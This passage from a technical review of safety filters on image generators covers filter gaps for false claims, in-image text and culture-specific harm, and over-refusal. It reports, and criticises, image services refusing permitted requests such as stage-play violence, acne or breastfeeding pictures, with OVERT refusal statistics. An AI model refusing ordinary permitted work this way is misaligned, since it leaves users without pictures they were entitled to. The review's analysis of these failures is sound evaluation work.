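| Output: Q16 | 31% | 48% | 33% | 57% |
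| Output: GPT-4o | 11% | 32% | 9% | 28% |
| Checking the claim first | 76% | 93% | 36% | 68% |

Many of the filter results are impossible under the paper's definition, which counts an attempt as intercepted if it fails to produce a fully successful picture. By that definition, no defence should score below the top row. The filter rows may instead count only what each filter flagged. They are safer to treat as rough evidence that conventional filters stop few false claims, as one would expect, since the filters are designed to detect other things.

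Q16 did best of the six, perhaps because it tends to flag unpleasant scenes and many of the claims concern crimes, disasters and military action. If so, it would also flag pictures illustrating true reports of the same events, which would make it useless to a news organisation.

The researchers' own remedy is to instruct the image model, in the prompt, to check the central claim against its own knowledge and refuse if the claim is false, misleading or impossible to verify. Fiction and satire are exempt. Compared with the top row, this raised the share of failed attempts by 53 percentage points for GPT-Image-2, 49 for Nano Banana 2, 42 for Seedream and 25 for Grok.

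Instructing a model to check the claim works because some models can identify false claims when asked but don't use that ability when they generate images. When the researchers asked directly, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified all the claims as false, while Grok Imagen 2.0 identified 58% and Seedream 5.0 Flash 46%. The instruction is of limited use for the last two because it can't supply knowledge they lack.

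It is also unclear how many true claims the remedy would block, because Ye and colleagues didn't report this. When they asked the same models to judge true statements, the models got between 93% and 99% right. Recent news is likely to be the hardest case for the remedy. A model can't confirm from its training data that an earthquake happened yesterday, and its instruction is to refuse whatever it can't verify. The researchers suggest that future systems consult reliable outside sources before drawing, which would help with recent events but make each check slower.

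### Offensive or misleading text inside images

Almost all the formats in that study depend on legible text, which image models could rarely produce a few years ago. Now that they can, services that check for vulgar and toxic language only in the prompt, as Google Cloud does, can miss it in the image. The check works if the user dictates the words, but not if the user asks for a crowd with angry placards and lets the model choose the slogans.

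An output check then has to read any text in the picture as well as judge what the picture depicts. It can extract the text with a character-recognition program and give it to the same kind of classifier that checks prompts. Image models still misspell words and distort letters, so the extracted text can contain errors. When Ye and colleagues had three of the image models answer questions with pictures, they gave GPT-5.4 both the picture and the extracted text, because the text alone was less reliable. A safety check could also use both.

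Giakoumoglou and colleagues found hateful pictures with explicit text that all three of their image moderators had missed. They suggest that misspelled, distorted or tilted words may be part of the reason, but they didn't measure pictures with text separately. The two newest image models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, produced hateful pictures for 62% and 70% of the hate prompts, compared with 28% to 36% for the three older models. The newer models' ability to write legible slogans may explain some of this difference. If so, the moderators' failure to catch hateful text will matter more as image models improve.

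GPT-4o can read text in pictures, but as an output check it intercepted no more than a third of the false claims on any of the four image models. Reading the text can be enough to catch a slur, because the words themselves are harmful, but catching a false headline also requires knowledge of the facts.

### Harms that only one culture recognises

Some pictures are offensive only to people who know a particular symbol or custom. In part of East Asia, for example, a person's name written in a certain colour of ink can be a death omen. A check that applies one standard everywhere is likely to pass such a picture even where it is offensive.

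Jang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *CuRSE-Bench*, tried to measure how well checks catch harms that take local knowledge to recognize. They collected symbols, gestures and practices with a harmful meaning in one of six regions, and required at least two documented sources for each. A language model then placed them in descriptions of everyday scenes without explaining that meaning. At least one native speaker from the region reviewed each description and confirmed that it was harmful there. The benchmark contains 10,709 of these prompts and 2,648 others whose harm is obvious without local knowledge.

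The researchers had the same language model score how strongly each scene represented a given kind of harm, from 0 to 10, with and without cultural context, so that they could compare the judgements. To provide the context, they gave the model a short text about a region's history, religion and social norms, and had it play the part of an anthropologist who specialised in that region.

On the culture-specific prompts, the judge with the relevant regional knowledge gave an average score of 7.74 and the judge without it 6.92, a gap of 0.82 points. On the prompts with obvious harm, the gap was −0.02, so the regional judges were not harsher across the board. The gap was widest for political harm in East Asia, at 2.15 points. The region with the smallest gap, at 0.55 points, was Europe, where many of the symbols are far-right codes known around the world.

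In another test, the researchers gave the East Asia judge a text about European symbols. Its average score on the East Asian prompts was 7.16, compared with 7.45 with no text and 7.67 with the correct one. The wrong text was worse than none, perhaps because it directed the model's attention to symbols that weren't there. A service with users in many countries therefore can't expect the check to work everywhere if its policy covers only one region's symbols.

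The 0.82 gap doesn't show how much harm a real filter would miss. The researchers told both judges which kind of harm to look for, and this probably explains why even the judge without cultural background gave such high scores. A filter in a real service isn't told what to look for in each prompt and might do much worse.

The result also depends on the wording of the instructions. In a pilot with 120 prompts, the gap was 0.59 under the wording the researchers chose, but it disappeared (−0.10) under another wording that told every judge to consider coded and culture-specific meanings and told the regional judges not to exaggerate. Perhaps the judge without cultural background already had much of the necessary knowledge and only needed an instruction to use it. If so, a service could improve a guard model by adding a sentence to its policy.

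But such a reminder could also make the check more likely to flag harmless scenes. *CuRSE-Bench* can't measure that, because every prompt in it is harmful somewhere. In ordinary use, most pictures of a given gesture or piece of clothing are harmless, even in the region where it can offend.

The researchers also tested two existing moderators. Llama Guard 4, a successor to LlamaGuard-3, blocked 54.4% of the culture-specific prompts and 50.5% of those with obvious harm. It was therefore no worse at recognising culture-specific harm, although Meta designed it for conversations and it missed almost half of each set. The results for individual categories do suggest a cultural blind spot, as it blocked 58% of the prompts about political harm but only 37% of those about religious harm, which often depends entirely on a symbol. However, neither category includes prompts with obvious harm for comparison.

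The Stable Diffusion safety checker blocked under 1% of the pictures that an older image model made from the culture-specific prompts. It also blocked only 3% of the pictures from the other prompts, so the low rate reflects the checker's list of concepts, which are all sexual, more than the prompts' cultural content.

The best evidence that the prompts are harmful comes from the human reviewers, but only 26 people covered six regions. South America had one reviewer from Brazil and one from Argentina, and India had one reviewer. The collection omits Africa, Central Asia and Oceania. It is a useful sample of culture-specific harms, but it can't show how well a check covers any particular country.

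### Prompts in other languages

Giakoumoglou et al. and Jang et al. both used only English prompts, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their results therefore don't show whether a check that works in English also works in Hindi or Arabic. Jang et al. point out that a filter designed around English words has less information to use when a prompt is in another language, and that prompts that refer to local customs are often in the local language.

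Language coverage should differ between kinds of check. A blocklist covers only the languages it is written in, and a text classifier may be unreliable in languages that were rare in its training data. A guard model based on a multilingual language model should do better, though probably not equally well in every language.

A service could also translate each prompt into English and check the translation. Many services already use a language model to rewrite prompts, so they could translate in the same step. But translation can lose slang, puns and allusions, which often carry the meaning the check is meant to detect.

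An output check has the advantage that the language of the prompt doesn't affect whether a picture is bloody. This advantage is lost when the harm is in text inside the picture. For example, a check that reads only English would miss a Tamil slur on a poster.

### Coverage by harm

The table below collects the results for each kind of harm. The percentages come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable, and many of the results for input checks come from prompts that state the harm unusually clearly. The table leaves out CSAM, which has to be detected with the hash lists and specialised classifiers described earlier.

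| Harm | Input checks | Output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Good on clearly worded prompts: a text classifier stopped 92–99% | Mixed: a specialised classifier stopped 82–88%, and two commercial tools caught 30% and 71% |
| Violence and gore | Fair to good: 61% for bloody content, 87% for weapons | Fair: two commercial tools caught 63–69%, and Q16 stopped 57–73% |
| Self-harm | Probably good on explicit prompts, which a text classifier scored as highly violent | Poor at a threshold of 0.5 for OpenAI's tool (15%), which flags many of the pictures as violence instead |
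| Hate | Good on abusive wording, uncertain on polite or coded wording | Poor: two commercial tools caught 4–7%, and ShieldGemma 2 caught 56% with many false alarms |
| Stereotypes | Same as for hate | None: three tools did no better than guessing |
| Crime and illegal trade | Varied: 96% for drugs, 55% for illegal trade | Varied: Q16 stopped 67% for drugs, 12% for illegal trade |
| Logos and cartoon characters | Poor with a text classifier (15–29%), good with a list of the right names | Poor with older filters (0–4%), uneven with vision-language models |
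| Political figures | Fair with a text classifier (66%), good with a list of the right names | Poor with older filters (0–17%), good with vision-language models |
| False claims | Poor with conventional filters, better when the image model checks the claim first (36–93%) | Poor with conventional filters, which don't establish whether a claim is true |
| Culture-specific harm | Uneven: Llama Guard 4 blocked 58% of political and 37% of religious prompts | Very poor with the Stable Diffusion checker (under 1%) |
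| Offensive text in the picture | Possible only when the prompt contains the words | Possible only if the check can read text in the relevant language |

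## How often do the checks stop harmless requests?

How often the checks stop harmless requests depends mostly on how closely those requests resemble harmful ones. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* reports that image services from Google and OpenAI blocked 3.6% and 0.7%, respectively, of requests for harmless edits to everyday photographs. In an earlier test with harmless prompts on subjects such as crime, violence and private records, ChatGPT refused more than half. The rate also depends on what counts as a mistake, which differs between the input and the output.

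### Two meanings of "false positive"

A false positive is a harmless prompt that an input audit blocks or a harmless picture that an output audit blocks. These definitions can conflict because harmful prompts often produce harmless pictures. In tests by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, for instance, only 47.6% of prompts for sexual content produced sexual images.

Suppose a user asks for pornography and the model draws a clothed couple on a sofa. The prompt breaks the rules, so an input audit is right to block it. If an output audit blocks the picture, that is a false positive, because the picture shows nothing prohibited.

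OpenAI tested a model behind ChatGPT Images 2.5 with difficult prompts that it had designed to produce forbidden images. The test produced a safe image in 77.0% of cases and a forbidden image in 1.09%, and the other 21.9% were blocked. An input audit that blocked all these prompts would have made no false positives by the first definition, but at least 77% of its blocks would have been false positives by the second.

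In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the second definition to both kinds of check. They generated images from the risky prompts in I2P, had GPT-4o decide which images were safe, and counted how many of the safe ones each filter would have blocked. *Latent Guard*, which checks only the prompt, would have blocked 29.3%. Some of those prompts probably did ask for something harmful, so this figure probably includes some that *Latent Guard* classified correctly.

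The output checks also flagged safe images, 16.9% of them for LlavaGuard and 37.7% for ImageGuard. Some of ImageGuard's false positives may be differences in policy rather than errors, for example on portraits of politicians.

*GuardT2I* had by far the lowest false positive rate of the four filters, at 0.8%, but it did far worse on the harmless look-alikes that Li and colleagues used. The comparison also doesn't include recall, and a filter that flags almost nothing will have few false positives. A false positive rate is therefore informative only alongside the share of harmful requests the same check catches at the same threshold. OpenAI (2025) tracked both kinds of error when it tested image generation in GPT-4o.

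### Why most blocks can be wrong

As with CSAM classifiers, a low base rate can make most of a check's blocks wrong. Suppose a service receives a million requests, and its check has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate:

| | If 1% of requests are harmful | If 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct blocks | 9,000 | 900 |
| Wrong blocks | 19,800 | 19,980 |
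| Precision | 31% | 4% |

The number of wrong blocks hardly changes between the columns, while the number of correct ones falls by nine tenths. In general,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate.

When harmful requests are rare, reducing the false positive rate (f) improves precision far more than raising recall (r) does. In the first column, perfect recall would raise precision only from 31% to 34%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 48%. For half of all blocked requests to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% in the first column and 0.09% in the second.

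If every harmless request has a 2% chance of being blocked, a heavy user who makes 50 of them has a 64% chance of at least one block. In practice, the chance varies with the subject of the request. A lecturer who needs anatomical drawings may be blocked every day, while someone who draws landscapes may never be.

Returning several pictures per prompt has a similar effect. If a service makes four images and its output audit wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones, the chance that it blocks at least one of the four is

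1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

This assumes that the errors are independent. Four pictures from one prompt usually look alike, so a check that wrongly flags one is more likely to flag the others. The true figure is therefore between 2% and 8%.

If the service withholds only the wrongly flagged picture, most users still receive the other three. If it withholds the whole set, up to 8% of harmless requests return nothing, and any mistakes by the input audit add to that figure.

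### OVERT: harmless prompts that look harmful

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, measured over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. They built a collection of 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories as follows:

1. They took harmless questions from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for testing chatbots, and had GPT-4o sort them by category.
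2. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, turned the questions into descriptions of images and wrote variations on them. The existing questions about discrimination and violence were unsuitable, so Gemini wrote new prompts for those two categories.
3. Gemini then judged whether each prompt really was harmless, and a program removed near-duplicates.
4. The researchers sent each remaining prompt eight times to Chameleon, an open model from Meta, and kept the prompts that it refused often enough.

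The resulting prompts include requests for a scene from a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger, James Bond's driving record, and fireworks destroying buildings in the video game Minecraft.

The researchers had used Gemini to check its own output, so two of them reviewed a sample of 100 prompts in each category. They agreed with Gemini on 93% to 100% of the prompts it had classified as harmless, depending on the category.

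Gemini produced the harmful set of 1,785 prompts by changing a sample of the harmless prompts just enough to make them harmful. The researchers reviewed 200 of the altered prompts and considered 4.5% of them safe.

They then tested five services on up to 200 harmless prompts per category, and on the harmful prompts. They counted a response as a refusal if the service returned no image or a black one. For ChatGPT, which they tested by hand, they used 100 prompts per category. They set FLUX1.1 Pro to its lowest tolerance for unsafe content and ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the safety checker. The table gives the share of prompts that each service refused:

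| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3 through the API | DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 36.0% | 7.5% | 88.0% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| Public information about organisations | 17.5% | 22.0% | 91.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 9.5% | 5.5% | 47.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Discrimination | 13.0% | 11.0% | 28.0% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Self-harm | 18.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 4.0% |
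| Sexual content | 68.0% | 34.0% | 36.5% | 62.0% | 7.5% |
| Illegal activities | 48.0% | 42.5% | 74.0% | 72.5% | 1.5% |
| Unethical and unsafe actions | 19.5% | 20.0% | 57.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Violence | 32.5% | 15.0% | 34.0% | 86.5% | 1.5% |
| **All harmless prompts** | 29.1% | 18.5% | 51.7% | 35.9% | 2.0% |
| **All harmful prompts** | 48.6% | 57.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% | 3.0% |

These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers chose prompts that another model, Chameleon, had already refused. The selection rule also differed between categories, which distorts comparisons between them. For illegal activities, the researchers kept only prompts that Chameleon had refused all eight times, but for privacy, copyright, self-harm and sexual content, one refusal was enough. The high rates for illegal activities may therefore partly reflect the stricter rule.

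The same selection may partly explain why ChatGPT and FLUX1.1 Pro refused more of the harmless prompts about illegal activities than of the harmful ones. ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. Chameleon had screened only the harmless prompts, so these may have contained more of the words that trigger refusals. Cheng and colleagues instead suggest that the refusal mechanisms of both services have serious flaws.

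Some refusals may also have been justified. The researchers had three vision-language models vote on whether the pictures that the services returned for harmless prompts were harmful. The average share voted harmful ranged from 5% to 11% across the services. The share was highest for copyright, at up to 24.5%. *OVERT* treats the educational use of copyrighted characters as harmless, but a company might reasonably forbid it.

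Services differ in which harmless prompts they refuse, and the differences fit the checks they use. According to Cheng and colleagues, FLUX1.1 Pro relies on a check of the finished picture. It refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about organisations. A bloody dagger looks much the same on a stage as at a crime scene, and a page of contact details looks like any other document. DALL·E 3's API also checks the prompt with a language model, which can take into account that the dagger belongs to a play. The API refused only 15% of the harmless prompts about violence.

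Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the fewest false refusals because its check refused few prompts of any kind, including only 3% of the harmful ones.

### The same model in ChatGPT and through the API

ChatGPT and the API, which developers use to build their own products, both ran the same image model, DALL·E 3, but ChatGPT refused 51.7% of the harmless prompts and the API refused 18.5%. ChatGPT also refused more of the harmful prompts, at 76.3% compared with 57.2%. Per hundred prompts of each kind, ChatGPT stopped about 19 more harmful ones and 33 more harmless ones than the API did.

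Cheng and colleagues guess that both versions use the same filters but that OpenAI set a stricter policy for ChatGPT because it serves the general public. The differences look more like separate rules for particular subjects than a general increase in caution. Refusals rose from 7.5% to 88% for privacy but hardly at all for sexual content and self-harm, whereas lowering one threshold for everything should have raised them in every category. ChatGPT even refused fewer of the harmful self-harm prompts than the API did, 57% against 74%. ChatGPT's language model may also have declined some requests before they reached the image model's filters.

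A published refusal rate for "DALL·E 3" could be off by a factor of nearly three, depending on where the researchers used the model.

### Newer services

Newer models have replaced all five of these systems. No test like *OVERT* covers the newer models in the same detail, but several recent studies measured refusals of harmless requests as a secondary result.

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* tested image editing with two models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini. It used the same instructions for every picture, such as improving the brightness or blurring private details. Some pictures were safe but had a sensitive theme, such as those from a collection about violence. Google's model blocked about 11% of harmless edits to these pictures and OpenAI's blocked about 7%, compared with 3.6% and 0.7% for everyday photographs. Because the instructions were identical,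 the subject of the pictures must have caused the difference.

The study's headline rates are higher, at 14.0% and 11.5%, because they include requests to make unsafe pictures safer. Each service blocked about 20% of those requests. A service could therefore refuse a news editor's request to obscure the injuries in a war photograph, even though the edit would reduce the harm. The researchers argue that services should allow such edits.

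*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with short descriptions of people in ordinary scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track. The study was about stereotypes, but it also recorded how often each service returned a picture. GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of requests, and Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2%. Most of the missing pictures were for prompts about race, religion or profession, but so were about two thirds of all the prompts. Some of the failures may have been technical faults, but a gap this large suggests that Google's service is stricter about pictures of people.

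GPT Image 2 still refuses some harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that the model refused to draw a map for a fictional escape from a mental hospital.

A low rate of false refusals can also mean that a service refuses very little. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 11 image generators 669 requests for pictures that are harmful because of what they help people do, such as forged records. GPT Image 2 refused 5.4% of them, the highest rate of the 11. Nano Banana 2 refused 3.0%, though it returned nothing for a fifth of the innocuous scenes in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. The two tests differ in many ways, but they suggest that a service can be too cautious about one subject and too permissive about another.

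### Whose harmless pictures nudity checks flag

False positives also fall more heavily on some people than on others. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran three programs that detect sexual images on photographs that other researchers had already labelled by the apparent gender, skin tone and age of the people in them. One program was the Stable Diffusion safety checker. The second was a conventional image classifier, and the third was a small classifier that uses CLIP embeddings. The photographs came from two collections, one of captioned pictures from the web and one of everyday scenes. The researchers treated all the photographs as harmless and counted every flag as a mistake:

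| Program | Web pictures of women | Web pictures of men | Everyday scenes with women | Everyday scenes with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The CLIP classifier flagged women in the web pictures 28 times as often as men. It made only one mistake on 11,685 pictures without people, so a test limited to such pictures would have made it look almost perfect.

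Many of the flagged women were eating, playing sport or posing for the camera. To find out what triggered the flags, Leu and colleagues estimated how much each part of a picture contributed to the score. Women's faces were the main trigger for the CLIP classifier. In one picture, the woman's face contributed more than the much less clothed man beside her. The Stable Diffusion checker also reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, which fits its list of sexual concepts.

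Part of the gap between women and men in the web pictures may reflect a real difference in content. The researchers note that the web collection has looser inclusion rules and may contain more borderline pictures, and some of the flagged ones had a sexual tone. If websites publish more such pictures of women than of men, a fair classifier would also flag more women. But this can't explain the flags on ordinary activities, and two of the three programs also showed a clear gap on everyday scenes.

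All three programs flagged pictures of lighter-skinned people more often than pictures of darker-skinned people. This result is less certain because the collections contained about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. The age results are more worrying. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 9.1% of pictures of children under 15, compared with 4.0% of pictures of adults aged 30 to 64. Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes. A parent who wants a picture of a baby in a paddling pool may therefore have requests blocked more often than most users.

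A later study found the gender gap in some other classifiers but not all. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three different programs on 3,173 artistic nudes from the WikiArt collection. They also used 143 artworks that social media platforms had removed and 3,043 pornographic images. They counted all art as safe:

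| Program | Flagged WikiArt nudes | Flagged removed artworks | Flagged pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.0% | 34.7% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.8% | 47.9% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 7.4% | 21.5% | 72.2% |

NudeNet flagged significantly more female nudes than male ones (8.3% against 5.5%), as did Private Detector (7.7% against 4.5%). OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35% of each. These gaps are much smaller than the largest one that Leu and colleagues found, perhaps because every picture in this collection shows a nude, so the programs relied less on faces.

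Neither study used AI-generated images, for which flags are harder to interpret. As the section on harm amplification described, image models sometimes sexualise women when the prompt doesn't ask for it. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used a nudity detector to measure this tendency in generated pictures, so it treated a flag as evidence about the image model, whereas Leu and colleagues treated a flag as a mistake by the detector. If a service blocks a generated picture of a woman giving a lecture, the image model may have sexualised her or the detector may have made a mistake, and the user loses the picture in both cases.

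### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Cheng and colleagues found that services that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean the services ranked in the same order on both measures. They call this a fundamental trade-off between safety and usefulness. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a similar correlation of 0.836 among language models that answer in text.

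Making a single check's threshold stricter stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. If services all had classifiers of similar quality and set different thresholds, we would expect a strong correlation between the two rates across services. Such a correlation doesn't show that a better classifier would have the same trade-off.

DALL·E 3, used through the API, is an exception in the *OVERT* results. It refused more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and fewer harmless ones, which shows that one service can do better than another on both measures. The 0.898 correlation comes from plotting each service separately for four groups of harms. Ranking the five services by their overall averages instead gives a correlation of 0.7, or 0.4 without Stable Diffusion 3.5, which refuses almost nothing. Four or five services are too few to establish any correlation.

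Among the nudity classifiers, NudeNet flagged fewer artworks than OpenNSFW2 in both art collections and caught slightly more pornography. Private Detector flagged the fewest artworks but missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive about nudity rather than better at recognising art.

*FVH-Bench* shows that a better method can improve a check without a new model. Zhu and colleagues tested several detectors on 500 harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones of the same types, such as diagrams and official-looking documents. GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy caught 62.6% of the harmful pictures. The researchers then had the model check separately, for each way a picture can help someone do harm, whether the relevant content was present, whether the harm was substantial, whether the picture's design supported it, and whether the context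 made it harmless. With this method, it caught 90.8%. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 49.8% to 80.4%. Neither model flagged any of the harmless pictures with either method.

More information can also help. In the same test, Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% of the harmful pictures when given only the picture and 43.0% when also given the prompt, again without a false alarm.

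The divided method needed an average of 1.57 model calls per picture instead of one. Its gains are somewhat uncertain because its developers built the test, and because zero mistakes in 200 pictures is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, if 1% of pictures were harmful, more than half of the blocked pictures would be harmless.

Even the best classifier will make some mistakes, because the check lacks the information it needs. If 100 requests give a check exactly the same information and 30 of them are harmful, the service must either block the 70 harmless requests or allow the 30 harmful ones. The holiday card in front of the Eiffel Tower is one such case, since the prompt and the photograph don't show whether the person pictured has agreed. The service can improve its decision only by obtaining more evidence, such as proof of consent.

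Where that isn't practical, the service has to decide which mistake is worse, and the answer can differ between customers. The hosting company Replicate acknowledges that its image checker sometimes flags safe content. It keeps the checker on for people who use the Stable Diffusion XL and Flux models on its website, but lets developers who use the API turn it off and supply their own.

A service can also avoid some refusals by changing the request or the picture. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts before sending them to the image services. The rewriting reduced refusals, but only 66% of the rewritten prompts about sexual content and 44% of those about illegal activities kept their original meaning.

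*SafeEditor* edits the finished picture and rejects it only if it is still unsafe after three rounds. On prompts from *OVERT*, it rejected 0.13% of the safe pictures, compared with 10.5% for LlavaGuard. The 0.13% does not include harmless pictures that it altered but did not reject.

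## What does a user experience when a check fires?

When a service blocks a prompt, the user usually finds out quickly and loses little. When it blocks the finished picture, the user has already waited for it and perhaps paid for it. Sometimes the user doesn't notice that anything was blocked, because the service has changed the prompt or left out one of the pictures without saying so.

### Waiting and paying

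The prompt checks described earlier take between about a millisecond and 0.4 seconds. Generating a picture can take far longer, up to two minutes for complex prompts according to *Image generation*, OpenAI's current guide for developers. A user can therefore revise a rejected prompt almost at once, but may wait up to two minutes before learning that a picture was rejected. Checking during generation shortens this wait but doesn't eliminate it.

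A blocklist or classifier gives the same result for the same text every time, so resubmitting a blocked prompt unchanged won't help. An output block is less predictable because each attempt produces a different picture. Suppose an output check wrongly flags half the pictures from a harmless prompt, and each attempt takes two minutes. The user will need an average of two attempts, or four minutes, to get one picture. One user in eight will be blocked three times in a row and may conclude that the service has banned the subject.

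Billing rules for blocked requests differ between companies. When Google's Imagen blocks a picture, the developer sees the message "You will not be charged for blocked images", according to Google Cloud. The available evidence for OpenAI is complaints on its user forum, which could describe billing errors. In *Image Generation*, one user reports being charged once generation begins, even if a later check stops the picture, but not for prompts that fail before then. In *Credits charged for pre-compute moderation blocks?*, another user reports losing credits on Sora, OpenAI's video service, for requests that it blocked almost immediately.

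If the service charges for blocked pictures, a false alarm costs one person little. OpenAI's listed prices for a square picture from GPT Image 2 range from $0.006 at low quality to $0.211 at high quality. But a developer who made 100,000 high-quality pictures a month and lost 2% of them to false alarms would pay about $420 a month for pictures that nobody saw.

### Refusals, missing pictures and black screens

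In their 2024 study, Riccio and colleagues tested three models from Stability AI, along with Midjourney and DALL·E 3, which they used through Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. They encountered six kinds of response:

- The service rejects the prompt and generates nothing.
- The service generates pictures, classifies them as unsafe and shows none of them.
- The user gets a black screen.
- The service asks for a more specific prompt.
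- The user gets fewer than the usual four pictures.
- The service blurs or pixelates the pictures.

Rejecting the prompt was the most common response, followed by withholding all the pictures. The last four kinds of response were specific to Bing. A user who gets a clear refusal at least knows that a rule is involved. A user who gets two pictures instead of four may assume something went wrong, and a user who is asked for a more specific prompt may waste time adding details to a request that the service won't fulfil.

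Imagen's responses also depend on where the block occurs. If Imagen blocks the prompt, the error message says that the prompt contains "sensitive words", suggests rephrasing it and invites feedback. If it blocks some of the pictures, the developer may receive only the others. In Google Cloud's example, a developer requests four pictures and gets two, with no mention of the missing ones unless the developer has turned on an option to report reasons. Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists this option as on by default, so results may depend on the version the developer uses.

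Even then, the reason may be hard to understand. Some Imagen models return only an eight-digit code, which the developer has to look up in a table. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer had requested a close-up of a man named "John Smith". The message said that Imagen had filtered out all the images, which suggests a problem with the pictures. But according to Google Cloud's table, the accompanying code means the filter detected a celebrity in the prompt. Several public figures have been called John Smith, so the name probably caused the block.

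Another developer, posting as ApsidD, received no explanation. In *Empty response from Imagen 3 with status 200*, the developer reported that a prompt for a country's president worked, but a prompt for two presidents meeting returned no picture. The response had the status code for a successful request, so the developer could not tell from it whether the prompt had been blocked or a technical fault had occurred. The same prompt worked on ImageFX, Google's own image website.

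Users of OpenAI's models report similar differences between products. In *API Issue*, a forum thread about GPT Image 2, one developer requested six pictures of a goth-themed television aerobics class and received only an error message, which said that the output check had blocked the request because of sexual content, although the prompt asked for a non-sexual scene. ChatGPT produced a picture from the same text. Another participant had trouble with a prompt for a woman getting ready for a party. A third used only the API and had not had the problem.

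In *Vertex API image safety might be bugged*, a user of Google's API describes a picture that worked in the Gemini app but not through the API, even with the adjustable filter for sexually explicit images turned off.

These complaints are the reverse of the *OVERT* results for DALL·E 3, where ChatGPT blocked requests far more often than the API did. They come from people who were annoyed enough to post, so they don't show how common such blocks are. They do help explain why blocks can seem arbitrary, since a user who sees the same request succeed in another of the company's products has little reason to believe it was unsafe. The two products may use different thresholds, or ChatGPT may send the image model a different description from the one the user typed.

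### What the 805 attempts were about

Riccio and colleagues chose their 161 prompts to cover subjects that can attract social stigma, such as illness, poverty, sex work and political extremism. Most asked for a realistic picture of a person. The services blocked about 24% of the 805 attempts, and the table shows how many of the five models restricted some of these subjects:

| Subject of the prompt | Models that restricted it |
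|---|---|
| An online sex worker | 5 |
| A breastfeeding baby | 4 |
| A person with anorexia | 4 |
| A person with syphilis | 4 |
| A pole dancer | 4 |
| A victim of sexual abuse | 3 |
| A non-monogamous person | 3 |
| A person with severe acne | 2 |
| An obese person | 2 |
| A drug dealer | 1 |
| An assassin, a smuggler or a mafia boss | 0 |

The services blocked pictures involving bodies and sex more readily than pictures involving crime. The researchers note that most blocked pictures of a pole dancer, whose job is legal, while all allowed pictures of a mafia boss. They also argue that blocking pictures of menstruation, childbirth and illness reinforces taboos. It is worse than an inconvenience for someone with severe acne to ask for a picture of a person like themselves and learn that the service classified the result as unsafe.

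DALL·E 3 on Bing restricted the most prompts and Midjourney the fewest. Bing's handling of political prompts was especially hard to predict. It returned a full set of four pictures for a communist dictator, but fewer than four for a liberal, conservative, socialist or capitalist president, and a black screen for an environmentalist president.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers sent each prompt to each model only once, and a second attempt could have produced pictures that passed the output check. The 24% does not estimate how often ordinary users are blocked, because the researchers chose sensitive prompts deliberately. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study.

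Google's image search returned thousands of results for every prompt. The researchers point out that people who search for images can turn off the filter for explicit results, whereas image generators usually decide for the user. OpenAI's API now has a less restrictive moderation setting, but the app's developer chooses it, not the person using the app.

### Rewritten prompts

A service can also change a request instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an early example, in which ChatGPT rewrote the user's request before sending it to the image model. The rewriting added detail, but it also enforced rules by removing the names of public figures and describing branded products in generic terms. A user who asked for a picture of a named politician could therefore get a picture of someone else.

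ChatGPT also specified the gender and race of people the user hadn't described, because the image model otherwise tended to draw people who looked white, young and female. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. *OVERT* later reported that its own rewritten prompts could also change in meaning.

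The same system could also replace a picture that failed an output check. If the classifier detected sexual content, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier's score to steer the new picture away from it. A user who asked for a woman giving a lecture, and whose first picture was sexualised, would get a more suitable one instead of a refusal. On prompts chosen to provoke this problem, the share of sexual or borderline pictures fell to 0.7%.

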